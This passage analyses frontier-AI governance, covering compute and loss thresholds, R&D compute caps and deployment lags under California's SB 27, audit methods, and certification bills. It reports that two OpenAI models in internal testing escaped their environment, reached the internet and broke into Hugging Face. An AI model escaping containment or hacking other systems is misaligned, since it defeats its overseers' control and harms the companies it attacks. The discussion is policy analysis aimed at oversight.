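Pre-training is now a poor guide to what a finished model can do. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss figures and discussed OpenAI's. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three OpenAI models had almost identical losses, between 0.902 and 0.904, but very different scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4o scored 127, o1 142.5 and o3 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

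The scale built by Ho and colleagues gives some idea of how much compute that gain was worth. GPT-4o scores 1.77 on it and o3 scores 2.51 at its highest setting. To get the same improvement from extra compute alone, with the algorithms of GPT-4o, a developer would have needed:

e^((2.51 − 1.77) ÷ 0.168) ≈ 80 times as much

The multiple ranges from 40 to nearly 500 across the separate values of k for the three families of Meta models. This rough calculation suggests that a law counting only pre-training could put two models in the same class even when one was a whole generation ahead. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds the same shift more broadly. The best score on its index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did in the two years before, and the change came roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning and models that reason at length.

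A law can count the compute used for reinforcement learning. The definition in SB 53, quoted on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, adds the compute from fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to that of the original run. This closes the most obvious loophole, but the total doesn't reflect the extra ability gained when reinforcement learning adds more per FLOP than pre-training did.

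Distillation is harder to deal with. A developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, and the small model picks up much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute. A company could train the large model with 2×10²⁶ FLOP and the small one with 10²⁴, and only the large one would exceed California's threshold. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* notes that New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, until amendments in March 2026 brought it into line with California's wording. The European count is broader because it includes the generation of synthetic data, so some of the compute used to produce the large model's answers should count toward the small model's total.

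Distillation would weaken a worldwide ban less than it weakens a reporting law, because a ban would leave developers no new models above the threshold to distill. The danger comes from models that already exist when the ban begins, or that a developer trains legally and offers to the public.

A developer can also make a model more capable after training by letting it work longer on each question, and the training total doesn't include that compute. If two companies released models with the same training compute, the one that used a hundred times more compute on every answer would have the more capable product. But Barnett points out that if dangerous results require huge amounts of inference, secret users would need a large cluster, which an authority might already be watching.

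### The incident that SB 53 missed

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident itself, although California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not require it to. The state said that the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, as Pho reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026).

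McCandlish blamed the compute threshold. According to IT之家, the incident fell outside the rules because they relied on 10²⁶ FLOP alone. If the two models were below that threshold, California's rules failed in their first year to bring to light the kind of event they were meant to reveal.

OpenAI's requests suggest a different cause. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. Nothing in the request depends on the size of a run. The state's phrase "reporting threshold" is ambiguous, since it could refer to how serious an incident must be before a developer has to report it.

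Both explanations could be true. Without the training totals of the two models, we cannot tell whether a threshold of 10²⁵ would have been enough. AB 1's proposed cut in the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ is therefore a reasonable response to Anthropic's disclosure, but it may not address the Hugging Face break-in. A lower threshold would not help if the duty to report still began too late.

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend to the legislature, by January 1, 2027, and every year afterward, whether to update the law's definition of a frontier model, including its compute threshold. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold does well on the first two criteria. It does badly on the third while developers keep their compute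 totals secret, though a test of ability would also require access to the model.

### The dispute over 10²⁵

Anthropic supported SB 53, which set its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, and called that threshold a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for models from large developers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for federal safety legislation.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized the lower threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, on November 30. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he put the leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times higher. If he is right, the threshold would catch many developers whose systems are well behind the frontier. Complying with safety rules costs about the same for companies of any size, so large laboratories could absorb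 the expense but smaller rivals might not.

Four days later, McCandlish said that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, and considered that reasonable. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it cannot see their figures. If it is right, more of its capable models fall between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, the range the change would newly cover.

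The disclosure weakens the factual part of the objection. If models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP have advanced the frontier, then 10²⁵ FLOP is within a factor of ten of the training compute of some of the best systems. Sacks may still be right about the largest runs.

The hardware for a 90-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $180 million to build. If that cost is spread over five years of use, the run's share is about $9 million, before electricity and staff. A well-funded startup could pay this, so a threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP would cover more than the largest companies. It would still exempt most academic and volunteer work. Covenant-72B, for example, used about a twentieth of that compute, and the Marin project's large run should take about a quarter.

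A revenue test addresses most of the remaining objection. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Anthropic's recommendation concerns large developers. Under such a rule, a startup that crossed 10²⁵ would face lighter duties or none. Anthropic's willingness to accept the duties is weaker evidence that the rule is fair, since Anthropic can easily afford compliance staff and Sacks's complaint was that smaller companies can't.

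The growing number of covered models is a more lasting problem. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that wants a narrower definition, objects that a category meant for a handful of exceptional systems will include a couple of hundred. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover even more. Epoch AI's projections rely on outside estimates that now look too high for at least one company, but the number of models above the threshold will probably still grow. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more ordinary models while missing exceptional ones that efficient developers build with less compute.

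### Other ways to draw the line

Legislators could base the threshold on spending instead. Michigan's House Bill 4668 would cover any company that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. At the hardware costs above, $5 million pays for about 6×10²⁴ FLOP, so the bill is in some respects stricter than a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Accountants can audit spending, and the test spares small developers. But $5 million buys a more capable model every year, as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, so a fixed sum becomes outdated even faster than a fixed number of operations.

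A test based on revenue alone would be even simpler, but it would miss rich laboratories with no product and secret government projects.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers agree on limits based partly on pre-training loss. Unlike a FLOP count, loss reflects improvements in pre-training algorithms. Kaplan objects that it misses reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876, lower than o3's, but was less capable, scoring only 137 on the capability index. A limit set between their losses would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3. According to Lorica, Anthropic also worries that companies whose pre-training is limited would do more reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems.

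A loss limit is also easy to cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, which would make it worse at predicting ordinary text and so raise its loss. They still think a loss limit would help somewhat alongside other measures. But no meter or satellite could check compliance, and each company measures loss on its own data.

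The most direct approach is to test what a model can do. Kaplan would replace a single cap with a capability score, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Kaplan would also place outside auditors inside the companies. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on dangerous abilities and revise it regularly.

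| Basis for the rule | Known before training? | What outsiders can check | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Upper limit from chips and power | Better algorithms |
| Spending on a model | Roughly | Accounts and purchases | Cheaper training |
| Developer's revenue | Yes | Accounts | Rich developers with few sales |
| Pre-training loss | As a forecast | Little without access | Reinforcement learning |
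| Tested ability | No | Results, with access to the model | The model already exists |

The EU's AI Act already combines two of these. A developer above the Act's compute line can try to avoid the extra duties by showing that its model is less capable than the leading models. The Commission can also change the line without a new law to account for better algorithms and hardware. This is sensible for a reporting law, because a low compute line puts little burden on an honest developer if it can use a test to get out of the heavier duties.

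Comparing a model with the current leaders has a drawback for fixed dangers, such as help with designing a pathogen. A model that can give such help remains just as dangerous after better models overtake it, but it might no longer count as exceptional. The tests would need an absolute standard for such abilities.

Testing has a more basic problem for a ban, because a model can't be tested until someone has trained it. An authority could test newly trained models and use the results to set a compute limit for the next ones, but it would have to repeat the tests often. If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell sixfold each year, a limit that was right in January would be about two and a half times too high by July.

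## Could a cap on a company's research computing be enforced?

A compute limit goes out of date as developers find better algorithms, which they do by running experiments on AI chips. Some recent proposals would slow this research by restricting how much of a company's total computing goes to building more capable AI, whatever the size of any single training run. Auditors could probably enforce such a rule against a handful of large American companies, but only with access to internal records, because counting chips from outside shows how much computing a company has but not how the company uses it.

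### From one run to a whole company

An R&D compute cap limits the share of a company's computing that may go to building stronger models. Unlike a threshold for single training runs, it also counts the computing used by small experiments and by AI agents that write research code.

This computing seems to matter a great deal to the speed of progress. METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to the company's use of AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, because a company whose researchers get faster will also buy more chips to test their ideas. The essay uses a simple model by Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to:

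(research labor)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If research labor stayed the same, halving R&D compute would slow software progress by about 27%. The real effect would probably be larger, because AI agents supply some of the labor and run on the same chips.

Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that delaying individual training runs works less well than capping research computing. Researchers keep improving their algorithms while a run waits for approval, so the company can make a sudden jump in capabilities once the run begins. Rivals might also steal the unused improvements.

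A cap expressed as a percentage would loosen as companies grew. If a company's total computing doubles in a year, 20% of it supports as much research as 40% did at the start. The authority would have to keep lowering the percentage to compensate.

Many of the same proposals also include a deployment lag, which makes a company wait before using a new model in its own AI research. A cap slows research immediately, while a lag has most of its effect later, when AI does most of the research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally combine the two for that reason.

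### What SB 27 would do

California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, does combine them. State Senator Josh Becker introduced the bill on December 7, 2026. The fullest account of its terms is *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and wrote Plan A. According to that analysis, the main limits apply to a "very large frontier developer", meaning a company that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months, counting computing and staff pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

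If a company spreads the cost of its hardware over five years, $1 billion pays for about 90,000 H100s for a year, not counting electricity and salaries. Few companies do research on that scale. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill targets the five fastest-moving laboratories.

| Provision | What it would do | Start |
|---|---|---|
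| R&D compute cap | Limit the share of computing for frontier research, including training, experiments and AI agents | April 1, 2027 |
| Deployment lag | Keep a company from using a new model in its own frontier research for a set period | April 1, 2027 |
| Further limits | Let the state's Office of Emergency Services slow progress in other ways or set a minimum share for safety | July 2027 |
| Independent checks | Require outside verification of the companies' reports | October 1, 2028 |

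The lag applies to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. During the wait, the company may train the model, evaluate it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security work. The wait runs from the last change to the model's weights. If the lag were 60 days and a company finished a model on May 1, its researchers could start using it on June 30. If they adjusted the weights on June 20, they would have to wait until August 19.

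Companies would also have to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing among risk reduction, research and customers. The reports would also describe what the companies' models can do and include staff surveys on how much AI speeds up their work. The Office of Emergency Services could then tighten the limits, though Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* says it would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options. Focal News reports that the office would adjust the caps every quarter, which would let it keep up with growing companies.

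The bill does not yet specify its most important numbers, which are the share of computing a company may use for research and the length of the lag. A company could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day or, if higher, a percentage of its worldwide annual revenue that the bill also leaves blank. At $1 million a day, a year-long violation would cost up to $365 million. That is far more than the $1 million per violation under SB 53, but about 1% of what Colossus 2 had cost by August 2026. Whether the fine deters anyone will therefore depend on the missing percentage. Only the attorney general could bring a case, and the bill has no criminal penalties.

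The April start is ambitious because California laws normally take effect the following January unless two-thirds of each house votes to treat them as urgent. Congress could also block SB 27 by passing the draft federal law that would override state rules on AI development.

### Accounting for every chip

To enforce a cap, an auditor has to know what each chip worked on. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a method with five steps:

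1. **Log.** The company records every job that runs on its chips, including the type of chip, the hours used, the person or program that started the job and any other jobs it launched. For customers' requests, the log also notes whether the company later trains on the answers.
2. **Convert.** The company turns the hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100-equivalent hours.
3. **Classify.** AI and human reviewers sort the jobs. Anything that makes models more capable counts as capabilities research, even if it also makes them safer. Idle chips get a category of their own.
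4. **Disclose.** Every two weeks or so, the company publishes the shares, an estimate of the error and short descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities research.
5. **Audit.** An independent auditor checks the disclosure against the log.

Suppose an invented company has 200,000 H100s and 120,000 GB200s, and counts each GB200 as 2.5 H100s. Its disclosure might look like this:

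| Use | H100s | GB200s | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 150,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 | 40% |
| Capabilities research | 20,000 | 72,000 | 200,000 | 40% |
| Safety research and misuse monitoring | 20,000 | 12,000 | 50,000 | 10% |
| Idle | 10,000 | 16,000 | 50,000 | 10% |

Step 2 matters because this company keeps most of its newer chips for research, so simply counting chips would put capabilities research at only 29%. How customers' requests are classified also matters. If the company trained on a twentieth of the answers it gave customers, the computing behind those answers would move to the second row and raise that row's share to 42%.

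Under a 20% cap, the company would have to shift 100,000 H100-equivalents to other uses, but it could keep them running and earn money by renting them to customers. In Dean and Larsen's example, capabilities work falls from 66% of computing to 20%, and the customers' share rises to 51%. A cap is therefore much cheaper than the shutdown that Barnett describes as a last resort.

### How much an audit could miss

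Dean and Larsen think the basic version of their method would not withstand the pressure of a real slowdown. A company might falsify the log, or staff might do so without telling its leaders. Researchers could also get around the cap without an explicit lie, by using another company's chips, which would not appear in the log, or by describing borderline work as safety research. These two weaknesses are among those that most worry Dean and Larsen.

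Customer privacy creates another gap. Some customers pay for a service that keeps no record of their conversations, so the log would record how much text the model processed but not its content. An auditor would have trouble telling whether such a customer was really a research team.

Random checks help with mislabeled projects. Suppose a tenth of the computing that a company classes as non-capabilities work is really capabilities research. If the auditor picks 30 projects in proportion to their computing, the chance of picking at least one mislabeled project is:

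1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

But the company writes the descriptions, so the auditor would have to inspect the code and data to tell what the project really was.

Dean and Larsen estimate that, with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. This estimate is a judgment about a design, not a trial result, and they say they are not very confident in any one detail of the proposal. If the 6% refers to all of a company's computing, the invented company could hide 30,000 H100-equivalents. Under a 20% cap, it would then have 130,000 for research instead of 100,000. By Greenblatt's formula, with labor unchanged, the cap would slow its software progress by 18% instead of 27%.

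That much cheating would weaken a cap without defeating it. If auditors missed the same amount under a ban on large runs, the ban would fail, because 30,000 H100s could complete a run of almost 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. An R&D cap is easier to enforce in this respect, since it still has an effect when auditors miss one violation.

Lifland says auditors have to confirm that the company used its declared chips as it claims and that it has no others. A large undeclared cluster has a physical footprint, so a registry, sales records and satellite images could all help reveal it. These sources are of little use for checking how the declared chips were used, and even technical checks inside data centers have trouble distinguishing a model that writes research code from one that answers a customer.

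Enforcing a deployment lag requires the same accounting. The auditor has to confirm that no internal job uses a model still in its waiting period, and that the company does not receive research done by a model on sale to customers.

### Gaps in the bill

Lifland and colleagues strongly support SB 27 and advised one of its sponsors, the Secure AI Project, so their criticisms are meant to strengthen the bill. They worry most about the exemption for models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, because a company could do its research with these smaller models, which neither the lag nor the cap would cover. They think a new model just below the threshold can probably already outperform the older, larger models that a company could use under a lag of several months.

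The rates in the previous section suggest that this depends on the size of the older models. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, a new model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would match a three-month-old model trained with about 1.6×10²⁵. At MIRI's sixtyfold rate, it would match one trained with 2.8×10²⁵. At either rate, it would fall well short of a three-month-old model trained with nearly 10²⁶. But some of Anthropic's recent models used considerably less than 10²⁶, and distillation could transfer much of a large new model's ability to a small one, unless the final bill prevented it. Removing the exemption, as Lifland and colleagues recommend, would be safer than relying on a particular rate of progress.

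The exemption also makes it easier to escape the bill altogether. The $1 billion test counts only research on models above 10²⁵ FLOP, so a company could move some of its spending to smaller models and fall below $1 billion.

Another problem is that the bill counts operations but lets each developer choose how to measure them. Suppose the invented company's chips ran at 40% of their peak speed in research and safety work, and at 20% when serving customers. Its capabilities research would be 40% of the total if the company counted the operations its chips could perform, but 57% if it counted the operations they actually performed. If the bill allowed both methods, the company would surely choose the first. It could also assign its research to whichever chips its method undercounted. Companies with several types of chip could do this more easily, which would be unfair to the others. A single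 conversion table set by the state would fix much of the problem.

The cap would apply for 18 months before an independent party had to verify companies' reports, and the regulator could not audit those reports itself until then. A company that misreported its computing in April 2027 might not face an outside check until October 2028. This delay is hard to reconcile with the bill's purpose, since several members of the AI Futures Project expect AI to match or exceed the best human AI researchers during 2027.

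Research could also move to other companies. A startup could use a large developer's newest model for AI research without any lag, and its computing would not count toward the developer's cap. If the startup then sold its results to the developer, the developer would avoid both limits. Lifland and colleagues also find the definition of the lag somewhat vague. An engineer who asks a new model to fix a bug in a training program may or may not be using it to "materially improve" the training process.

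### Would it slow progress enough to be worth it?

In a blog version of their proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in ability driven by AI research on AI, by about a year. Lifland and colleagues call a delay of about a year "quite optimistic" for SB 27. A lag alone would have a much smaller effect. Using the AI Futures Project's takeoff model, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 60-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by only 126 days, because research would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All of these estimates come from the same group or its model, so none is an independent check on the others.

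A cut in research may not be necessary. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing among capabilities research, safety research and customers. When the company expanded safety research early by taking chips from customers, the probability of catastrophe fell from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under a more optimistic assumption. Of the tested rules that also cut capabilities research, the best lowered the probability by less than one additional percentage point. The result depends heavily on how quickly safety research yields benefits, which nobody knows. Still, it suggests that the minimum share for safety, which the Office of Emergency Services could set under SB 27, deserves as much attention as the cap. Such a minimum would need the same audits, and companies would have the same incentive to mislabel their work.

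Some critics see the bill as regulatory capture, meaning that the largest companies would benefit from rules that burden their rivals. Mowshowitz replies that the meaningful restrictions apply only to the largest companies and would put them at a disadvantage. His reply is persuasive for SB 27, since companies that spend less than $1 billion on research would be exempt from the cap. Among the covered companies, though, a percentage cap favors those with many customers. Under a 20% cap, a company with 500,000 chips could use 100,000 for research, while a rival with 200,000 chips could use only 40,000, even if both had used 100,000 before.

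Mowshowitz also reports that the pseudonymous commentator Roon has doubts about caps based on a fraction of compute, while several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support the bill. Mowshowitz endorses the bill because AI may begin to improve itself within a year. A year earlier, Mowshowitz would not have endorsed it, for fear that a state would implement it badly.

A more general objection is that supporters have not agreed on what a slowdown means. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warns that favoring "pacing" is much easier than defending any of the flawed ways of doing it. SB 27 partly answers this by naming specific mechanisms, but until legislators fill in the blanks, nobody can say how much it would slow anyone down. Opponents also fear that China would overtake American companies. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the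 United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that this would matter more than a few months' lead in research.

### Anthropic's voluntary delays

Anthropic has tried milder versions of these measures without a law. In September 2026, its chief executive explained why in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI had begun to speed up AI research drastically that summer, and that the attack on Hugging Face showed what misaligned agents could do. He called for common limits on the rate of progress, and for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with nearly the same access as employees.

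In a second essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable but proposed legislation that would include speed limits on self-improvement. One of these limits would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for its own AI research. Anthropic committed itself to a 14-day wait. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days.

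Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei said no safety or security incident prompted the decision, and called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay probably set the company back by less than six weeks, because its researchers could keep improving the methods for the run while they waited.

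An outsider could verify very little of this. Anthropic's chips would keep running during the delay, since the company could use them to serve customers, run experiments or further train existing models. Satellite images of Colossus 2, which Anthropic shares with other companies, would show the same warm roofs and spinning fans whether or not Anthropic had delayed the run. Even if power readings showed no large training run, they would not prove that Anthropic had planned to start one in November.

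The 14-day wait is even harder to observe, because the new model would run on the same chips as the old one. Customers might notice when the model went on sale, but they could not tell when Anthropic's researchers began to use it. Published reports would not establish that date either, because Amodei admits that Anthropic is still "choosing what to include and omit" from them (Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

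Evaluators inside the company could check both commitments. To check the wait, they could compare when the weights last changed with when the first research job used the model. To check the delay, they could read the earlier training schedule and search the job logs for an undeclared run. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. The evaluators would still need a complete inventory of the company's chips, including rented ones, because a run on a cluster missing from the logs would go undetected.

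## Does the hardware help to enforce certification?

Under a certification rule, a developer could not use a new model until evaluators, who might work inside the company, judged it safe enough. Hardware helps an authority find the developers who need certification, and companies that rent out chips could turn away developers who lack it. But an authority cannot tell from chips or power meters whether a model has passed a safety test, and they are of little use once people can run copies of the model elsewhere.

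### Before training, internal use or release

How easily an authority can catch a developer who skips certification depends on when the rule requires it.

| Approval required before | Physical trace of a breach | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A large run on thousands of chips | Job logs, staff |
| Internal use | Almost none | Job logs, staff, evaluators on site |
| Release | Little | The model is on sale |

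Training a large model without approval requires a lot of hardware. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs 32,000 H100s for 90 days, so an authority can look for sites of that size and ask their owners to show approval for what they are training. But approval comes before training, when there is no model to test, so the authority can judge only the developer's plans, security and forecast of the model's capabilities.

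Once training ends, the model is a file that anyone with access can copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, fills one terabyte. Sixteen H100s have enough memory to hold it, so two ordinary servers drawing about 22 kW could run a model that took 32,000 chips to train. Serving millions of customers takes far more chips, but a small research team or a thief doesn't need to. If employees started using an unapproved model inside the company, outsiders would find it as hard to detect as a broken deployment lag.

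An unapproved release is the easiest breach to catch. Catching it takes no evidence from hardware, because a company has to tell customers about a model to sell it. A private sale to a few customers would be much harder to notice.

However, a check before release can come too late. OpenAI was still testing two of its models internally when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In September, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and its allies, including Consumer Reports, wrote to Senate leaders about that summer's incidents. They asked for mandatory, independent audits and for more examination of models before internal or external use. Even these measures might not have prevented the break-in, because the models escaped during a test. Evaluators need a secure place to examine a dangerous model, and a rule that covers only use would leave testing unregulated.

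### Finding the developers who need approval

A compute threshold lets an authority start with the sites that have enough chips for a covered run. It can find these sites through a registry or satellite images, ask each owner who used the chips, and compare the answers with its list of certified developers. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would require any developer above such a threshold to submit its systems to a Department of Energy program for testing before selling them.

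This filter misses capable models that take less compute to train. The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning. Anthropic says most of the models it released in 2026 would fall below that threshold.

The July text also lets the responsible official raise the threshold but not lower it, so the official could not respond as algorithms improved. This is a serious flaw, but legislators could easily fix it by letting the official lower the threshold too. They could also cover all of a company's models once one of them exceeds the threshold.

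### Customer checks by cloud providers

Many developers rent their chips, and whoever owns those chips can cut them off. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose that governments use cloud providers to enforce rules on AI. Governments already use airlines this way, by requiring them to check passengers' identities and deny boarding, and banks, by requiring them to act against money laundering. For certification, the check could work as follows:

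1. **Identify.** The provider confirms who the customer is and who controls it.
2. **Meter.** The provider adds up the chips and hours that the customer buys, which it already records for billing.
3. **Classify.** From basic technical data, the provider judges whether the customer is training a model.
4. **Compare.** Once a customer's use passes a set amount, the provider asks for a certificate.
5. **Refuse.** If the customer has none, the provider suspends the service and tells the authority.

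Heim and colleagues think providers could probably do the metering and classifying with data they mostly have already. The amount that triggers a check can also be high enough to leave most customers alone. An H100 working with 8-bit numbers can perform about 2×10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak. The smallest number of chip-hours in which anyone could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP is therefore:

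10²⁵ ÷ (2×10¹⁵ × 3,600) ≈ 1.4 million

A training run at the legal threshold would take at least 640 or so H100s for 90 days, or about 1.4 million chip-hours, so a provider could safely ignore any customer who bought less. At 40% utilization with 16-bit numbers, the same run would take about 7 million chip-hours. Some customers who bought more than the minimum would therefore still be well below the legal threshold, and the provider would have to let them explain what they were doing.

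Companies that own their chips have no provider that could refuse them. Google trains models on its own TPUs, and SpaceXAI owns Colossus 2. Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to companies that supply their own computing, but Google would then be checking its own compliance. Renting creates a milder conflict of interest, because the largest providers have close partnerships with leading developers, as Amazon and Google do with Anthropic. A provider that refused such a developer would lose one of its biggest customers.

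An authority could audit these companies directly. If manufacturers ever build chips that need a license to run, it could also refuse to renew the licenses, but this would stop everything else those chips were doing.

Customers can also divide a run among providers. If a developer spread 7 million chip-hours equally among six unrelated providers, each would sell it just under 1.2 million and have no reason to ask for a certificate. Low-communication training makes this possible, with some loss of quality. To detect this, providers would have to send their totals to a central office to be added up. A developer that used six different names might still escape notice, and the shell companies that ordered Huawei's processors from TSMC show that using other names can work on a large scale.

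Matching a certificate to a model is harder still. According to Heim and colleagues, a provider currently needs access to a customer's code and data to tell what data the customer trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. A developer with approval for one model could therefore train a different one. A provider is also unlikely to notice a customer running an uncertified model on two servers, so customer checks are mainly useful for enforcing approval before training.

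### California's assessors

California has started to build a supply of assessors before requiring developers to use them. SB 53 lets companies design and publish their own safety practices while the state collects evidence on whether those practices work. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, concludes that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

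Governor Gavin Newsom has signed two laws that should help. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organizations, which can assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes both laws and says Newsom has ordered state agencies to speed up their work on them.

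Neither law, as the governor's office describes it, requires a developer to hire an assessor. A state report from November 2026 recommends that requirement, with independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. Under its proposals, the state rather than the companies would set minimum safety standards. Companies would need verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The report also recommends a power to cap recursive self-improvement.

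AB 1, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in December, would turn many of these recommendations into law. It would put evaluators inside frontier developers, create an emergency shutdown power and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz strongly endorses the bill, though he expects legislators to fix some technical problems. The Assembly speaker is a co-author and the state attorney general is a co-sponsor, so the bill has a better chance of passing than most of its kind.

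AB 1's compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would help determine which companies had to admit evaluators. Once admitted, the evaluators would matter more than the hardware, because they could read job logs and talk to staff.

Hardware would be more useful for enforcing a shutdown order than for enforcing certification. Power readings could confirm that a developer had switched off a cluster, and a cloud provider could cut the power if the developer refused. But if someone had already copied the model to two rented servers abroad, a Californian order would not stop that copy from running.

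### Three bills in Congress

Federal certification has so far been largely voluntary. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The White House's SI Force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

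That deadline appears in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), which also compares three proposals for a binding system. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
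| Lead sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who evaluates | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government staff inside companies |
| Control over release | Government may block a model | Every advanced model needs approval | Government may block a model after testing |
| Tests before internal use | Not among its main features | Not among its main features | Yes |
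| Limits on the pace of progress | No | No | Yes |

The MONITOR Act is the closest to a conventional licensing law. Targeted News Service carried Schiff's announcement of the bill on December 3. In September, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions. A ban on unapproved releases would be fairly easy to enforce against companies that sell their models openly, but it would do much less about a model that a company kept for its own research.

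Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), developers would also face civil penalties, and the government could stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger.

The draft would also let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) require "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". A limit on inputs could be a limit on computing, which auditors could check with the same job logs they would use for an R&D compute cap. To check a limit on capabilities, they would need to test repeatedly, and they could infer almost nothing about the results from a count of chips.

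Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three but point out that most of it would take effect only after 18 months. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year, so it would fall about fifteenfold in that time. The emergency power to halt a model would begin almost immediately, but without the evaluators the government would have to rely mostly on companies and whistleblowers to learn of an emergency.

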